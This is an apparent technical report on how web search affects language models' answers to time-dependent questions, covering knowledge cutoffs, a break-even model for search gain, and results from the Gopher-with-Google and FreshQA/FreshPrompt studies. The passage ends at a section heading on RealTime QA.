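# Web search and time-dependent questions in language models: when retrieval helps and when long prompts cancel the gain

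## Background: stale knowledge, retrieved text and long prompts

A large language model learns from a fixed body of text, so its knowledge stops changing when training ends, even as officeholders and prices change. The usual remedy is to search for newer text and add it to the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it answers. This often works, but it also adds old, irrelevant and misleading passages, and the model has more to sort through as the prompt grows. Since 2022, researchers have measured how the benefit compares with the harm on time-dependent questions, meaning questions whose correct answer depends on a date, whether stated ("in 2021") or implied ("currently", "the latest").

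### Why a trained model gives old answers

The answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" has changed often in recent years, and Liz Truss held the job for only forty-nine days. The government's own biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), dates Andy Burnham's appointment to 20 July 2026, and Petrov's *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed him as prime minister on 24 October. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UK Will Have Its Seventh Prime Minister in a Decade* (2026) counts six prime ministers who have stepped down since the 2016 Brexit referendum: David Cameron, Theresa May, Boris Johnson, Truss, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer.

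A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification sheet for one of the company's strongest models, gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June, so the training text may include that news, but it should include nothing about Burnham taking office four weeks later. Without search, the model was already out of date on who was prime minister when it was released. Anthropic gives the same cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

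A model's stated knowledge cutoff is approximate. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users when answers become unreliable, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, and a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating a model's knowledge cutoff from the outside, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly left by different stages of training. Still, an earlier cutoff generally means more stale answers. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, produced 190 cases of stale recall in 3,511 samples, while five models with later cutoffs each produced between 18 and 76. Some of that gap comes from the test design, because an earlier cutoff leaves more years of questions on which a model can be stale.

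A model may also give an outdated answer because its training text spans many years, so it has picked up both the old office-holder and the new one and still favours the old. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four open-weight models on 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of government, chief executive and head coach. Each model gave the former holder a higher probability than the current one on 53 to 54% of the records. The researchers then kept only the records where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. Of these, between 4 and 10% were true conflicts, in which the model gave the old name the higher probability without a date and the new name the higher probability with one.

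Putting a phrase like "As of 2024" in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts. I wouldn't

 read much into that rate, because a record counted as a conflict only if a dated wording had already tipped the balance. Conflicts of this recoverable kind made up at most about 7% of all records, far fewer than the half or more on which the old name led. A date in the question is cheap and sometimes enough, but it can't stand in for the missing fact.

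Models also have a rough sense of what year it is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening "In [year] there" and found the first year at which a present or future verb became more likely than a past one. Across 13 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants), that year fell within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. In 94.6% of 351 trials, naming a different current year in the prompt changed the year a model gave when asked directly, but it changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. It isn't clear that this mismatch makes factual answers worse, but it is a reason not to assume that a date at the top of the prompt updates everything else in the model.

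### Having the fact, finding it and reasoning about it

A model can fail a time-dependent question in three quite different ways, and search only directly addresses one of them.

A language model may lack the dated fact that a question requires. A model with no record of Burnham's premiership can't name him as prime minister, however well it reasons. Researchers measure the need for outside information with closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly from memory alone.

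A model may fail to find a fact that is in its prompt. Suppose a search for the current UK prime minister returns a 2023 profile of Sunak, a 2025 news story about Starmer and the government's page on Burnham. The last is the gold evidence, the document or passage that contains or implies the correct answer. The other two are distractors, documents that don't support the correct answer and may suggest a wrong one. Both were accurate when written and may well use the words "the prime minister".

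A model may also have every fact it needs and still reason wrongly about the dates. Temporal reasoning means working out order, duration or which fact held at a given date, as distinct from knowing the dated facts. *It's High Time*, a survey of the field by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), includes the question of who was UK prime minister when the Berlin Wall fell. The question contains no date, so the model has to date the event and then find whose term covered it. Another example is how old Barack Obama was when he won the Nobel Peace Prize, which requires subtracting his birth year, 1961, from the year of the prize, 2009.

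The needs overlap in practice. Picking Burnham out of the three documents above takes some temporal reasoning, if only to see that 2026 is later than 2025. But if a model is given the right passage and still answers wrongly, missing knowledge is not the cause, and knowing that helps a lot in deciding what to fix.

### From query to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, a term that dates from 2020, means looking up documents and giving them to a model along with the question. The simplest version sends the user's question, more or less as typed, to a search engine or a retriever, which is a program that ranks a collection of passages by relevance. Some retrievers match words, and others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare the lists. Neither method necessarily considers dates, so an old article about the prime minister can easily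 outrank a new one.

The program then selects the first k passages. Recall@k is the share of questions for which the evidence needed is among the first k retrieved passages. It never falls as k grows, since the top ten include the top five. With a web search engine, the selected text may be whole pages or only snippets, the short extracts that the engine shows with each result. Short passages keep the prompt small but can omit the sentence that gives the date, which longer passages keep along with a good deal of other text.

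Next, the program builds a prompt from the instructions, the selected passages (ideally with their dates and sources) and the question. The model reads the prompt and writes an answer. An error at any step affects the later steps. For example, if the evidence is not among the first k passages, the model cannot recover it by reading carefully.

The prompt has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Developers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of a million tokens for every current model, enough for several long novels. But long-context handling, a model's ability to find and use the relevant part of a long prompt, can fail on prompts much shorter than the window, and the position of the evidence within the prompt may matter too.

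This report distinguishes pasted search results from agentic search. With pasted search results, a program fetches the results and places them in the prompt before the model answers, so the model gets one batch of text and cannot choose what it contains. In agentic search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again before it answers. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its documentation between a quick search that passes along the user's query and a reasoning model that decides whether to keep searching.

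Agentic search can recover from a bad first query. If the first results disagree about who is prime minister, the model can search for the date of the last handover. But it can also read far more text this way, so prompts can still be long. OpenAI lets developers set the amount of search text the model sees to low, medium or high, and caps the context window for web search at 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take more.

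A model that decides whether to search can also fail by not noticing that a question requires it. *LLMLagBench* raises the possibility that models with search tools will miss questions that depend on time only implicitly. For example, the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" changes over time, but the question contains no date.

### How fast answers change

Some questions need a search every hour and some never do. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes:

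| Range | Classes |
|---|---|
| Hours | an hour, a few hours |
| Days | a day, a few days |
| Weeks | a week, a few weeks |
| Months | a month, a few months |
| Years | a year, a few years, many years |
| No change expected | never |

Their example of a question whose answer changes every few years is who the US president is, and their example of one whose answer never changes is the chemical symbol for gold. FreshQA, an earlier benchmark, uses coarser categories.

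They add a second label for whether the speed of change is steady. A stationary question stays in one class, while a non-stationary question moves between classes depending on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. The prime minister question is arguably non-stationary by this definition. It would normally belong in the "few years" class, but once Starmer had announced his resignation, the answer was due to change within weeks.

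The resulting dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions, of which 2,910 are stationary and 1,121 are not. Language models did most of the labelling. Llama 3.3 classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the main label. Three other models voted on stationarity, and the researchers overrode or discarded cases where the votes conflicted with the spread of the 13 answers. Six graduate students then checked a sample of 240 questions. Their majority judgment matched the dataset's class 76% of the time, or 81% if a neighbouring class counted as a match, and the stationarity label 78% of the time. This is decent agreement for a fuzzy task, though roughly one label in four would be open to dispute.

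The models tested often misclassified how quickly answers go stale, which gives them a poor basis for deciding when to search. The best of the six, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, picked the right class for 52% of questions after seeing a few examples, and came within one class for 79%. The researchers also gave it the same non-stationary question in two contexts, each calling for a different class. It got both right only 15% of the time, despite scoring above 45% on each context separately. These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may do better.

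### When search pays for itself

Search gain is accuracy with search results minus closed-book accuracy, in percentage points. It can be negative. Four quantities are enough for a simple account of it:

- r, the chance that the prompt holds the gold evidence
- a, the model's accuracy when it does
- b, its accuracy when it doesn't
- c, its closed-book accuracy

A share r of the questions comes with evidence and the remaining 1 − r comes without, so accuracy with search is a weighted average of a and b. Subtracting closed-book accuracy gives

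gain = r·a + (1 − r)·b − c.

Setting the gain to zero and solving for r gives the break-even point,

r = (c − b) / (a − b),

assuming that a is larger than b. Search has to find the evidence more often than this to be worth having. If c is larger than a, the break-even point lies above 1 and no search engine, however good, can help.

People tend to forget the term b. Useless search results can mislead a model and push b below c. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) covers this case, in which outdated documents override answers that the model would otherwise have got right. If the model instead fell back on memory whenever search results were useless, b would equal c, and search could never hurt as long as a was above c.

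In a hypothetical example, a model answers 30% of questions correctly from memory. Search puts the evidence in the prompt for half of the questions. The model answers 70% of questions correctly when it has the evidence and 15% when search fails to find it. Search therefore raises accuracy by 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. With these accuracy rates, search improves accuracy as long as it finds the evidence for more than 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%, of questions.

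In this example, adding more documents raises the share of prompts that contain the evidence to 60%. But the extra text also distracts the model, and accuracy falls to 55% when the evidence is present and 10% when it is absent.

| Invented example | r | a | b | c | Gain | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer documents | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 12.5 points | 0.27 |
| More documents | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 7 points | 0.44 |

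The answers got worse even though retrieval improved. If *a* and *b* had not changed, the rise in *r* would have increased the gain to 18 points. The fall in *a* removed 9 of those points, and the fall in *b* removed another 2. To match the original gain of 12.5 points with *b* at 0.10, *a* would have needed to be about 0.64.

A longer prompt can undo a gain in this way, and recall@k alone does not reveal it because recall only measures r. This account treats evidence as either present or absent, but a prompt often holds the right page alongside older ones that contradict it. It also hides a selection effect. Search probably finds evidence most easily for well-known subjects, which a model is also most likely to remember, so the value of a on those questions may overstate how much search helps. For that reason, c has to be measured on the same questions as r, a and b. Only experiments can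 show whether a and b fall as prompts grow, and whether they fall enough to outweigh the rise in r.

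## Gopher with Google Search: one web passage at a time, across six model sizes

DeepMind's *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether a language model could use web pages found by search and pasted into its prompt, with no further training. Several earlier teams had trained a model to work with a search engine, but this team changed only the prompt, so the method should work with almost any model. The largest model they used was DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on text up to November 2020. The scores are now out of date, but the experiment still shows quite clearly where correct answers were lost.

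Most of the results concern two sets of questions. Natural Questions (NQ) contains queries people typed into Google, collected around 2018, with answers from Wikipedia. Each HotpotQA question requires two linked facts. One asks how a woman's mother was related to the man who ruled Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. Scoring is harsh, since an answer counts only if it matches an accepted answer word for word, apart from minor tidying. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a study of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks, notes that human answers to the NQ test questions agreed with one another only 49.2% of the time, so scores near 100 are unrealistic.

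### Why the model read one passage at a time

The program sent each question to Google exactly as written, took the top 20 pages and extracted their plain text. The pages averaged 2,056 words, so 20 of them came to about 41,000 words. Gopher could take in 2,048 tokens. Of the five smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter one had the same limit and the other four were limited to 1,024. A single average page would have exceeded the limit of any of these models, even without the question.

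The program cut the pages into passages of six sentences and ranked them with TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. It kept the top 50 and gave them to the model one at a time. Each prompt held up to 15 worked examples (a passage, a question and its answer), then the new passage and the question. If a prompt was too long, the program dropped text from the start, so the model saw fewer examples. The model wrote four answers per passage, for a total of 200 candidates per question.

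The researchers used short passages partly because of the size of the context window, and partly because they expected that a model with only a handful of examples to learn from would find it harder to pick out the useful part of a longer text. Consistent with this, scores fell on every dataset when they put the question before the passage instead of after it. They suggested that this was because language models have trouble with longer contexts, but they didn't test that hypothesis separately.

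Reading passages one at a time lets r, the chance that the evidence is somewhere in the batch, rise without making any prompt longer. The difficulty is then choosing one answer from 200, many of which probably come from passages that don't contain the right one.

### Picking one answer out of 200

The simplest rule is to take the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, given the passage and the question. But a model can give a very high probability to an answer that is in the passage and wrong for the question. For example, if someone asks how many episodes the second season of *Breaking Bad* has and a passage covers only the first season, the model may answer "seven" with high probability.

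Lazaridou and colleagues tried three other scores. One weights each answer by how well its passage matched the question on TF-IDF, and this did worst on all four of their datasets. Another, the noisy channel, turns the problem round and looks at how probable the question is, given the passage and the answer:

score = p(question | answer, passage) × p(answer | passage) / p(question | passage)

In the example, a question about season two is improbable given a passage about season one and the answer "seven", so that candidate's score drops. By Bayes' rule the expression equals the direct probability of the answer, so a perfectly consistent model would rank the candidates the same way with either one. Language models aren't that consistent, and the two estimates presumably have different errors. The researchers multiplied the direct probability back in because the expression alone scored lower.

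The last score, a product of experts, combines all these probabilities, with weights tuned on a tenth of the data. It beat the simple rule on every dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model computed the extra probabilities, so the improvement didn't depend on a better scoring model.

### What search added for the largest model

Search raised Gopher's scores on both sets of questions, and a better way of choosing among the candidate answers raised them further:

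| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | NQ (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only, most probable of 50 answers | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| Search, most probable of 200 answers | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Search, best of 200 by the combined score | 38.4 | 30.3 |
| Gold evidence, most probable of 50 answers | 61.7 | 54.8 |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison because both use the same rule for choosing answers. Search added 6.9 points on NQ and 5.1 on HotpotQA. (Drawing more than 50 answers from memory didn't help.) The combined score added another 5.7 and 4.0 points, but the closed-book model never got a comparable improvement in how it chose answers, so the total gain of 12.6 points on NQ reflects both search and better selection.

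The correct answer appeared in the 50 passages for 85.0% of NQ questions but only 55.5% of HotpotQA questions. This measure, recall@50, uses the presence of the answer text as a proxy for real evidence. Searching for a two-step question word for word often returns pages about neither step, and the researchers suggested breaking such questions into simpler queries. Splitting pages into passages also seems to have lost some answers, since the full text of the 20 pages contained the answer for 92.4% of NQ questions.

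If Gopher had done as well with the passages it found as it did with gold evidence, and had got nothing right when search failed, it would have scored 0.85 × 61.7, or about 52%, on NQ. It scored 38.4%, so it lost about 14 points after search had found the evidence. The same calculation for HotpotQA gives 30.4%, almost identical to the real score of 30.3%. This suggests that the main problem on NQ was reading the passages and choosing an answer, whereas on HotpotQA it was finding the evidence. The estimate is crude, because an answer's text can appear by chance in an irrelevant passage and because the model can sometimes answer from memory when search fails.

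Gopher's tendency to copy fits this reading. Under the simple rule, 89.4% of its NQ answers appeared in the passage it had read, but only 32.7% of all its answers were correct. So for more than half of the questions, it gave an answer that appeared in the passage but didn't match the accepted one. Some of these were surely correct answers worded differently, but most probably weren't.

The researchers also varied the number of passages on NQ, using the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Going beyond the top passage improved accuracy. With the three richer scores, accuracy kept rising slowly as more passages were added, but with the simple rule it peaked and then fell. The researchers suspected that the models were giving high probabilities to wrong answers that appeared in the text. Extra passages could therefore reduce accuracy even though each prompt held only one of them, apart from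 the worked examples.

### Where a small model with search overtook a large one without it

The study covered six models from one family, all trained on the same amount of text. Lazaridou and colleagues published the smaller models' scores only as curves on a chart, but they state where the curves cross. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report that introduced Gopher, reports closed-book NQ scores for the same six sizes, using a prompt with 64 examples instead of 15. The table lists these scores beside the crossing points.

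| Parameters | Closed-book NQ, 64 examples (%) | With search, ahead of the closed-book 280-billion model? |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.8 | no |
| 117 million | 1.8 | no |
| 400 million | 3.4 | no |
| 1 billion | 8.1 | on NQ |
| 7 billion | 16.5 | on NQ and HotpotQA |
| 280 billion | 28.2 | on NQ and HotpotQA |

The 1-billion-parameter model must have scored above 25.8% on NQ with search, since it beat Gopher's score without search. Its closed-book score was about 8%, so search added at least 17 points or so, more than the largest model gained. The two baselines come from different prompts, but Gopher scored 28.2% with one and 25.8% with the other, a difference too small to change the conclusion. A model that remembers little has more to gain from a passage it can copy from. With only five passages per question, the 7-billion-parameter model already beat Gopher's closed-book score.

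This didn't carry over to questions that need more than copying. The team also tested FEVER, where the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions link unrelated facts, such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a particular war. Most of the small models scored near chance on both, with or without search. Search raised Gopher's score from 44.5% to 57.2% on FEVER and from 61.1% to 66.2% on StrategyQA. A passage can supply a missing fact, but it seems to do little for a model that can't combine facts, which temporal reasoning requires.

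Choosing among the candidate answers took a lot of computation. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, count 450 model runs per question under the combined score. Their own model, Atlas, has 11 billion parameters and learned to use retrieved text during training. With the same 15 examples and 50 passages, it scored 38.7% on NQ, slightly above Gopher. Atlas also reads each passage separately, but it combines the results before writing one answer, so it doesn't have to rank 200 answers. As context windows grew, most systems switched to putting every passage into one prompt. *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025) describes this change, and *R³AG* (2026) treats a single prompt with five documents as the standard set-up.

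### How much of this concerns time

Few of these questions depend on time. Zhang and Choi estimated that around 15% of NQ questions do. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used a language model to label the questions and counted 10.19%. There is no similar count for HotpotQA, but the worked examples in Gopher's prompt are mostly about fixed facts, such as birth dates and where an opera was first performed.

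NQ is also a poor test of whether search corrects outdated memory, because its accepted answers date from about 2018 and Gopher's training text runs to late 2020. Search mostly supplied facts that Gopher had never learned well. Newer pages could even lower its score. Izacard and colleagues give the example of a question asking when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham, where the accepted answer is 2018 although Ireland won there again in 2022. In their tests, Atlas scored 45.1% on NQ with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and 41.3% with one from December 2021.

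Lazaridou and colleagues ran one test aimed at time, using the dated questions from *SituatedQA*. Zhang and Choi built that dataset by asking crowdworkers for a short timeline of answers to each question, then adding a date to the question, such as "as of 2017". They also included questions whose answers don't change. On the test set, Gopher scored 12.1% without search and 18.9% with it, a gain of 6.8 points. Zhang and Choi's systems, trained for the task, scored 18.3% and 23.0%.

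The team then picked out about 80 questions that depend on events after November 2020, which Gopher couldn't have learned about in training. Search raised accuracy here too, but only to 12.5%, compared with 18.3% on the full development set. They attributed the lower score to conflicts between what the model had learned in training and what the passage contained. That may be right, but 12.5% of 80 is ten questions, and a six-point gap on a sample that small could easily be chance.

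Two other experiments from the period bear more directly on stale facts, and their results conflict. In the first, Zhang and Choi took a retrieval system trained on older answers and replaced its 2018 Wikipedia with one from February 2021. On questions whose answers had changed in between, the share with the correct answer in the top 50 passages rose from 35.4% to 60.3%, but accuracy rose only from 7.2% to 11.5%. The system usually retrieved the new answer but still didn't give it. Training on newer examples raised accuracy to 17.2%, still well below the 28.1% the system then scored on questions whose answers had stayed the same.

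Izacard and colleagues made the same kind of swap with Atlas and got a far better result. They used 806 fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott plays for. After training on the 2017 answers, Atlas scored 57.7% on them with a 2017 Wikipedia. With a 2020 Wikipedia and no retraining, it scored 53.1% on the 2020 answers, compared with 2.9% for a closed-book model. Atlas was trained from the start to rely on retrieved text, and these questions follow a simple template, so either could explain the better result.

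*Dynamic language understanding* (Gribovskaya, Lazaridou and Kočiský, 2022), a companion study from DeepMind, describes StreamingQA, a benchmark built on 14 years of dated news articles. Adding new articles to the searchable collection let models adapt quickly to new events, but systems with an outdated language model still did worse than those with a retrained one.

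## FreshQA: search snippets in the prompts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Most of the questions put to Gopher had fixed answers, and Gopher read its 50 passages one at a time. A year later, in *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions about the current state of the world. Their method, FreshPrompt, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a handful of short Google results together in a single prompt. GPT-4's score rose from 28.6% to 75.6%, a much larger gain than Gopher's, although part of it comes from how the team marked the answers.

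### The questions and the marking

NLP researchers and paid freelancers wrote questions of four kinds:

| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | The answer almost never changes | Which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II famously kept |
| Slow-changing | The answer changes over several years | How many vehicle models Tesla offers |
| Fast-changing | The answer changes within a year or less | Which game last won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize |
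| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play |

The test set has 500 questions, about 125 of each kind, and the team set the other 100 aside for later work. Some questions need one fact and others need several. To give the height of the world's tallest building, for example, the model first has to identify the building. The team left out questions whose answers change more than once a week, so FreshQA mostly lacks questions from the fast end of RecencyQA's scale. A question can change category. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 and would become a fast-changing question if he remarried.

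The team marked every answer by hand in two ways. Relaxed marking requires only that the main answer be right, while strict marking also requires everything else in the response to be accurate and up to date. For example, one model correctly named Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion but added a racing biography with several errors, so its response passes only the relaxed test. Two of the researchers separately marked the same 100 answers and agreed on 99% of the relaxed marks and 96% of the strict ones.

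Strict marking also penalises caution, which matters a lot for GPT-4. One model answered that, as of its September 2021 knowledge cutoff, the United Nations had 193 members. The number was right, but the answer failed the strict test because a reader couldn't tell whether the number was still current.

### Bigger models knew no more about recent facts

Vu and colleagues first tested models of 770 million to 540 billion parameters without search, all on 26 April 2023. The table gives strict scores for two Google families, T5 and PaLM. For these scores, each prompt began with five solved trivia questions that showed the expected style of answer.

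| Model | Parameters | Fast-changing (%) | Never-changing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 770 million | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 5.6 | 54.0 |

On facts that never change, the largest model did far better than the rest. On fast-changing facts, it answered 7 of 125 questions correctly, the same number as a model with about a fiftieth of its parameters and an earlier knowledge cutoff. Without the solved examples, PaLM scored 0.8% on these questions at both 8 billion and 540 billion parameters.

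A larger model is no better at answering questions about facts that changed after its training cutoff, and some of the few correct answers are probably luck. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama series in 2020 and was again the latest winner when the paper was written, so a model with 2021 knowledge could get that question right by giving an old answer. GPT-4 did best on fast-changing questions, with 12.0% correct under strict marking and 14.4% under relaxed marking, and it declined to answer 60% of them.

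### Building one prompt

FreshPrompt needs no extra training. For GPT-4, it works like this:

1. A program sends the question to Google word for word.
2. It collects ten ordinary results, three related questions that other people search for and three entries from question-and-answer sites. It adds the answer box (the direct answer that Google sometimes puts above the results) and the knowledge graph (a panel of facts) if Google shows them.
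3. It writes each item in the same five fields: source, date, title, snippet and the words that Google highlighted.
4. It sorts the items from oldest to newest and keeps only the newest ten.
5. It starts the prompt with five worked examples, each with a question, some search results, a short piece of reasoning and an answer.
6. It adds the new question, the sorted results and then the question again. The model writes its answer after that.

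GPT-3.5 got slightly fewer items in step 2 and only the newest five in step 4, because the prompt had to fit its context window. Sorting by date therefore affects which results are kept as well as their order, so Google's best match can be dropped if it is an old page. The team put the newest results last to make the model focus on them, citing earlier findings on how models use long prompts.

One of the worked examples asks when Amazon became the first listed company worth more than $3 trillion. It comes with three results, in this order:

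| Source | Date | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| cnbc.com | 3 January 2022 | Apple becomes the first US company to reach $3 trillion |
| bloomberg.com | 9 November 2022 | Amazon becomes the first public company to lose $1 trillion in value |
| barrons.com | 10 November 2022 | Amazon's value peaked at roughly $1.9 trillion in July 2021 |

The sample answer begins with a claim to give the most up-to-date information as of today's date. The reasoning that follows is that Amazon's market value peaked at about $1.9 trillion, so it never passed $3 trillion, and that Apple's did in January 2022. The example shows the model how to compare dates, correct a false premise, and present its answer confidently as current.

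The model runs once per question, while DeepMind's method needs 50 or more runs. Vu and colleagues left that method out of their comparison because of its cost, so the two have not been tested directly against each other.

### What the search results added

These are the strict scores, with Google's answer box or top snippet (marked as if it were an answer) for comparison:

| Strict accuracy (%) | All | Fast | Slow | Never | False premise |
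|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google alone | 39.6 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5, memory only | 26.0 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 58.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 56.0 | 46.4 | 60.8 | 80.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4, memory only | 28.6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 |

With search snippets in the prompt, GPT-4 gained 47.0 points overall and GPT-3.5 gained 30.0. Search helped even on facts that never change, where GPT-4 went from 64.3% to 94.4%, so the snippets also filled ordinary gaps in its knowledge.

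GPT-4 did well elsewhere but scored only 4.0% on slow-changing questions under strict marking, compared with 35.2% under relaxed marking. Much of the difference comes from the caveat "as of my knowledge cutoff", which strict marking penalizes and which FreshPrompt's worked examples replace with a claim to be current. GPT-4's overall gain from search shrinks to 31.4 points under relaxed marking, but its gain on fast-changing questions is 47.2 points under either kind of marking.

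Self-Ask, another method tested on FreshQA, has the model break a question into simpler ones and search for each. FreshPrompt beat it overall, by 14.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 27.8 with GPT-4. But on questions that need several facts, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either method (48.1% with Self-Ask and 47.2% with FreshPrompt). FreshPrompt sends only one query, the same limit that held Gopher back on HotpotQA.

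These scores are now out of date. In *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), the newer models tested scored between 55.3% and 74.3% on FreshQA without search, so the best of them roughly matched GPT-4 with search. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 with search scored 85.7% on a selection of 49 FreshQA questions. Scores from different years are only loosely comparable because the correct answers also change. The FreshLLMs team promised on its project page in October 2024 to update the answers weekly or on request, and *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a version dated 21 April 2026.

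### How many results, and in what order

The team varied the number of results in GPT-4's prompt. One-fact and several-fact questions here exclude those with false premises.

| Results in the prompt | All (%) | Fast-changing (%) | One fact (%) | Several facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4 | 40.0 | 66.8 | 46.3 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 78.0 | 57.4 |
| 10 | 75.6 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| 15 | 77.6 | 60.8 | 81.7 | 70.4 |

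A single search result more than doubled GPT-4's closed-book score. Going from five results to fifteen added 13 points on questions that need several facts and under 4 points on the rest. This makes sense, since one snippet rarely contains two of the needed facts. Sorting the results by date may also explain some of the rise. If the program kept only the newest result, it could easily have dropped a better match, and a higher limit restores the dropped results.

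The order of the search results mattered less. Three runs gave GPT-4 only the snippet from each result and differed only in how the results were ordered. GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the newest results last, 74.0% with Google's top results last and 72.4% in random order. Date order beat search order by only four questions out of 500. Adding the other four fields, including the date, gained another four questions, which is surprisingly little on a benchmark about changing facts. With ten snippets, GPT-4 could apparently find the relevant information regardless of its position.

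Removing the answer box lowered the score by 1.4 points, and also removing the related questions and other extras lowered it by 3.2 in total. Longer, chattier answers in the worked examples lowered the strict score by 2.6 points and left the relaxed score unchanged. GPT-4 got the main answer right just as often but added more wrong details.

Adding a one-sentence instruction to check whether the question had a valid premise helped both models on false-premise questions but hurt GPT-3.5 on the rest. GPT-3.5 rose from 36.3% to 59.7% on false-premise questions but fell from 62.5% to 27.1% on questions with valid premises, presumably because it started rejecting sound questions. Its overall score dropped by 20.8 points, more than the 14.2 points GPT-4 lost when the team cut its results from ten to one. With the same instruction, GPT-4 gained 6.4 points on false-premise questions and lost only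 0.6 overall.

### Did the stronger model gain more?

The headline scores suggest that a stronger model makes better use of search, since GPT-4 ended 19.6 points ahead of GPT-3.5 after starting only 2.6 ahead. But GPT-4 had ten results and GPT-3.5 had five. With five results each, GPT-4 scored 70.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.0%, a gap of 14.6 points. So about a quarter of the difference came from the number of results. (GPT-4's five also came from a slightly larger pool.)

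The marking accounts for most of what is left of the claim:

| Five results each | Memory only (%) | With search (%) | Search gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, strict | 26.0 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4, strict | 28.6 | 70.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5, relaxed | 32.4 | 62.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4, relaxed | 46.4 | 74.2 | 27.8 |

Under relaxed marking, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained about the same from search. GPT-4 led by 14.0 points before search and 12.2 after. Under strict marking, GPT-4 seemed to gain much more, mainly because its caveats had lowered its closed-book score.

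GPT-4 clearly made better use of the search snippets than GPT-3.5, but the experiment doesn't show that search helps strong models more than weak ones. It also can't show the effect of size, because the paper doesn't give either model's parameter count. The closed-book tests did compare sizes, but without search. The Gopher models are a cleaner test of size, and among them the 1-billion-parameter model gained more from search than the largest one.

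### Fifteen snippets still make a short prompt

Vu and colleagues took the rising scores as a sign that GPT-4 could handle a growing number of results, including conflicting ones. That is a fair reading only for the small range they tested. Each result in the Amazon example is about 50 words long, so fifteen come to roughly 700 words, while the pages retrieved for each of Gopher's questions total about 41,000.

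Snippets are also unusually clean text because a search engine picks the sentences that best match the query and leaves out the rest of the page. The extra results all came from roughly the first screen of Google's output, so even the fifteenth was probably a decent match. These prompts are therefore very different from one with a hundred passages of mixed quality.

GPT-4's overall accuracy rose as search results were added, but a, its accuracy when it had the evidence, could have fallen if a larger rise in r, the chance of having the evidence, hid the drop. The team didn't record whether each prompt contained the evidence, so we can't tell. The gains in overall accuracy shrank from 9.2 points for the first four extra results to 5.0 for the next five and 2.0 for the last five.

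In one run, increasing the number of worked examples from 5 to 15, each with its own search results, made the prompt longer without adding new evidence for the question being asked. GPT-4's score fell from 75.6% to 74.6%, a difference of five questions that could be noise.

### RealTime QA: what happens when search misses

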